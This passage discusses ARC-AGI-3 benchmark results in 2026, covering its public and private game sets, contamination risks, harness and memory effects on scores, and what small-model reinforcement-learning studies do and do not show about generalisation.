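*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides its games into three sets. The public games demonstrate the format. The semi-private games are for testing models that run on companies' own servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The fully private games are for the official competition. The designers deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

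Keeping the test games secret matters because models can learn about public games in pretraining. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games but warns that two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released after those games. Its tests hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model might still recognize a game from its appearance or the way the game responds to moves.

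High public scores can have other causes too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used software that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with another model or setting and kept the better score, which amounts to using test results to choose the model or setting for those games.

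A difference between public and private scores doesn't measure memorization, because the private games are harder by design. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, frontier AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind the benchmark. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the latest scores, which ARC Prize released on 4 December, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

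| Model | Standard software (%) | Software that preserves reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The gap between the columns comes from memory. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found the same effect in GPT-5.6, so the low scores in the summer were partly due to forgetting. For agents like these, a held-out score measures the model and its surrounding software together, so a comparison that changes both can't show which one generalizes.

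### Small models and frontier models

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the best current agents can master games that their developers could not have trained them on. The experiments with small models therefore don't show that language-model agents in general fail in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion weights and Liu and colleagues' had 8 billion, and both models date from 2024. Chen and colleagues trained no model with more than 3 billion weights and ran each experiment only once.

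The small-model experiments show that reinforcement learning in one environment can produce excellent scores on that environment's held-out tasks while barely improving, or even worsening, performance elsewhere. It is not known whether the same training would do this to a frontier model. Larger models probably depend less on any single environment. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 45.8% of Chen and colleagues' small Sokoban puzzles without training on them, compared with 25.6% for the 1.5B model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

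The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of pretraining, model size or software. Separating them would require repeating Xi and colleagues' experiment on a much larger model, which would be trained in one environment and tested in several others. Each score would then be compared with the model's score there before training.
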